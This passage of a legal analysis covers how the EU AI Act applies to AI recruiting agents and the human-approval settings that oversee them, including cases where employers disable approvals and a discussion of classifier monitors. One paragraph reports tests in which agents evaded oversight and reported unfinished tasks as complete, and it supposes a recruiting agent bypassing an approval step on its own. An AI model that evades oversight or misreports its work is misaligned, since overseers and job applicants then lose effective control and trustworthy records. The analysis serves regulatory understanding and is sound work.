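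CERRE notes that a general-purpose system usually has no conformity assessment, so there is also nothing to compare the agent with. In CERRE's harder examples, people use an assistant for part of a task. HR staff might rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and perhaps to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

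Agents can also drift after sale. Nannini and colleagues distinguish behaviour the provider anticipated, such as choosing among documented tools, from learning after deployment and from unplanned drift. Unplanned drift can include new ways of combining tools or a growing memory of past sessions. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements. That seems right if the drift could affect compliance, because the provider could not show that the agent in use still resembles the one it assessed.

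A deployer can cause a similar change by adding a tool. If the employer connects its recruiting agent to a social media search that the provider never tested, the agent may start assessing applicants by their posts, even if a recruiter still approves every rejection. CERRE lists added tools and data sources among the changes that may alter a system's risk profile. An employer should therefore check the agent's permissions as carefully as its approval setting.

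Researchers disagree about how far technical standards will help. According to Nannini and colleagues, a 2025 report by the non-profit The Future Society concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They read the January 2026 working drafts as covering part of the problem but leaving gaps where agents delegate to other agents, build up memory across sessions or discover new tools. CERRE's more basic concern is that even a good standard for high-risk systems does not help with an agent that nobody has classified as high-risk.

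### Five ways to use a recruiting agent

The table applies the Act to five cases, assuming that the high-risk rules already apply. In the first four, the employer uses the recruiting agent, which its provider assessed for hiring. In the fifth, the employer uses a general office assistant. No court has ruled on any of these cases.

| Case | Does the employer breach its duties? | Does the intended purpose change? | Does the employer become a provider? |
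|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter approves every action | No, if the recruiter has the necessary support (fairly certain) | No (nearly certain) | No (nearly certain) |
| Automatic approval within a range the provider assessed | No (fairly certain) | No (fairly certain) | No (fairly certain) |
| A supplied setting that the instructions forbid for hiring | Yes (nearly certain) | Only if human approval is part of the purpose (disputed) | Could go either way (uncertain) |
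| Custom code that bypasses an approval step | Yes (nearly certain) | Only if human approval is part of the purpose (disputed) | Probably yes (moderately certain) |
| A general assistant used for screening, although its provider excludes hiring | Yes, mainly a provider's duties (fairly certain) | Yes, for systematic screening (fairly certain) | Yes, for systematic screening (fairly certain); unclear for occasional help |

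If the employer requires **approval of every action**, it remains a deployer and follows the provider's instructions, but it might still breach Article 26(2) because the recruiter lacks the necessary support. If the agent takes six actions for each of 400 applications, a single recruiter has to answer 2,400 requests in seven hours, or one every 10.5 seconds. Most would concern trivial steps, such as opening a file. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the recruiter would be paying little attention by the time an unfair rejection came up.

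**Automatic approval within an assessed range.** Suppose the provider tested automatic rejections for applicants who lack a licence that the law requires for the job. The instructions allow up to 50 of these a day, as long as a recruiter reviews a sample of 20 each week and can reverse any of them. An employer that stays within these limits is following the instructions and using the system as the provider planned. If the employer applies the same rule to a job where the licence is only desirable, it is outside the assessed range. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated rejections, whatever the provider assessed.

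An agent for HR departments might offer a full-autonomy setting because it is useful for booking training courses. The instructions prohibit this setting for hiring, but the employer switches it on for all tasks, including hiring. The employer then breaches Article 26(1). Whether the employer also changes the system's intended purpose depends on which of the two readings of Article 3(12) applies.

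Whether the employer becomes a provider is as unsettled here as it is for the CV-screening system's automatic setting, because the original provider never assessed hiring at this level of autonomy. But the original provider warned this employer, so the employer can't claim that it relied on the menu, as an unwarned customer could.

A deployer can use custom code to bypass a control, even through an interface the provider permits. Custom code alone is not suspicious, because companies often connect agents to their own software. For example, the provider may document an interface that sends each approval request to the employer's HR system for a recruiter to answer. If the employer instead writes a program that answers "yes" to every request, it defeats the control. As with the confirmation script, this breaches Article 26(1) and is probably a substantial modification, although the employer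 can argue that a separate program leaves the system itself unchanged.

The agent might also bypass the control on its own. Nannini and colleagues warn that training can teach an agent to evade oversight, and they cite tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. If the recruiting agent bypasses an approval step, the employer has not disabled anything, and the provider has to explain why its design allowed this. But once the logs show the bypass, the employer can hardly keep using the agent as before.

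An employer may give a general office assistant a standing instruction to score every job application and propose whom to reject. The assistant was not high-risk before this instruction because its provider had consistently excluded hiring. As in CERRE's example of a recruiting tool built on a general chat system, the employer most likely becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c), which expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. The employer's defence that it merely misused the assistant is weak.

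The employer then has a provider's obligations, probably without access to the original provider's documentation. It would do better to buy an agent made for hiring.

Human approval does not help the employer in this case, because scoring applicants is high-risk with or without it. An employer that carefully checks every score from a general assistant therefore has heavier duties than one whose purpose-built agent automatically rejects 50 people a day. Only the purpose-built agent has been tested for hiring, which explains a difference that would seem odd from the approval setting alone.

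### The provider's responsibility for the settings it offers

A provider that builds a setting for agents to act without human approval will say that the customer decides whether to use it. Nannini and colleagues lend this some support, because they expect the standards to require that deployers can configure which actions an agent takes on its own, as the acceptable level of autonomy differs between fields. In their view, whether an action needs prior approval depends on the remaining risk, and approval matters most for irreversible actions.

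Even when customers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, Article 14 still requires the provider to identify suitable oversight measures, including for reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a quarter of sessions with a popular coding agent start without permission checks, the provider of a recruiting agent should foresee that employers will do the same. A sentence in the manual is a weak safeguard against misuse that the provider expects from many of its customers.

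A provider therefore does not breach Article 14 merely by letting deployers turn approvals off, but it has to address the risk. It can assess the system with approvals off and show that other measures are enough, or it can make that setting hard to reach when the system is used for hiring. If it does neither, an authority would have a good case against it, even if the employer is also in breach. The Act does not say this explicitly, and the provider could argue that Article 14(3)(b) allows it to leave oversight to the deployer.

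A provider might want to replace human approval with an automated check like Anthropic's classifier. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it let through. However, Article 14 requires that natural persons can effectively oversee the system, so a classifier alone cannot meet the requirement. It could still support a person by allowing routine actions and referring doubtful ones to them.

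How well this would work in hiring is unclear. Anthropic designed its classifier to catch actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. An unfair rejection looks the same as a fair one, so a classifier for hiring would need to detect poor judgement rather than dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems.

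The most direct protection would be for the provider to lock a minimum level of oversight. The provider could make full autonomy unavailable whenever the agent is connected to a recruitment database, or cap automatic rejections at a number the employer cannot raise. This would prevent accidental loosening and make deliberate loosening easier to prove, because the employer would have to break the lock. If the employer's own administrator controls the lock, it stops individual recruiters from loosening oversight, but not the employer.

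Strict locks can also weaken oversight. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were responding to constant permission prompts by skipping the checks entirely. A recruiting agent that asks about every trivial step might likewise lead employers to switch to custom code or to a general assistant with no safeguards for hiring. The minimum should therefore cover actions that affect applicants, such as rejections, but not routine calendar changes.

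Bristows suggests grading approvals by risk. Routine actions would run automatically but leave a log, more significant ones would go to a named approver, and the most serious ones would need sign-off or be blocked. The recruiting agent, for example, might book interviews on its own, ask a recruiter before rejecting anyone for lack of experience, and be blocked from ever deleting an application.

The provider should also document the range of settings it permits. For each setting, the instructions could state the uses the provider tested, the limits that apply and what people still have to check. An employer would then know whether it may raise the cap from 50 to 80, and an authority could tell a planned change from an unplanned one. Bristows similarly recommends recording the agent's tools, permissions, memory and behaviour at the time of the assessment and comparing the live system with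 that baseline. Documenting a reckless setting does not make it lawful, so a provider that permits automatic rejection for every job still has to show that this is safe.

A provider can also loosen oversight by changing a default, without any decision by the customer. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Users who had pinned a default kept theirs, and the change remained optional for enterprise customers at first. If the provider of a recruiting agent switched its customers from manual to automatic approval, the change would be the provider's own, and the provider would probably need a new assessment unless the initial one had covered the new default. An employer that noticed the change would still have to check whether the instructions for use allowed the new setting in hiring.

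### Who enforces the rules for agents

National market surveillance authorities will normally enforce the high-risk rules. Since the 2026 amendment, however, the AI Office is responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group provides both. If a model developer sells its own recruiting agent, the AI Office would supervise the developer as the agent's provider. If an independent software company builds the agent on someone else's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises only the model.

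An employer that only uses the agent remains under its national authority unless it belongs to the same group as the provider. If the employer switches on full autonomy against the instructions, two investigations can therefore follow. The national authority would investigate whether the employer breached Article 26, while the AI Office would investigate whether the provider should have offered that setting for hiring at all. The two bodies could disagree about what the provider's assessment covered, which may determine the employer's status.

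If the employer becomes a provider, by writing custom code or by using a general assistant to screen applicants, it will usually be using another company's model. A national authority would then supervise it as both provider and deployer. The AI Office would supervise the employer only if the employer's corporate group had developed the model, for example if a model developer used its office assistant to screen its job applicants.
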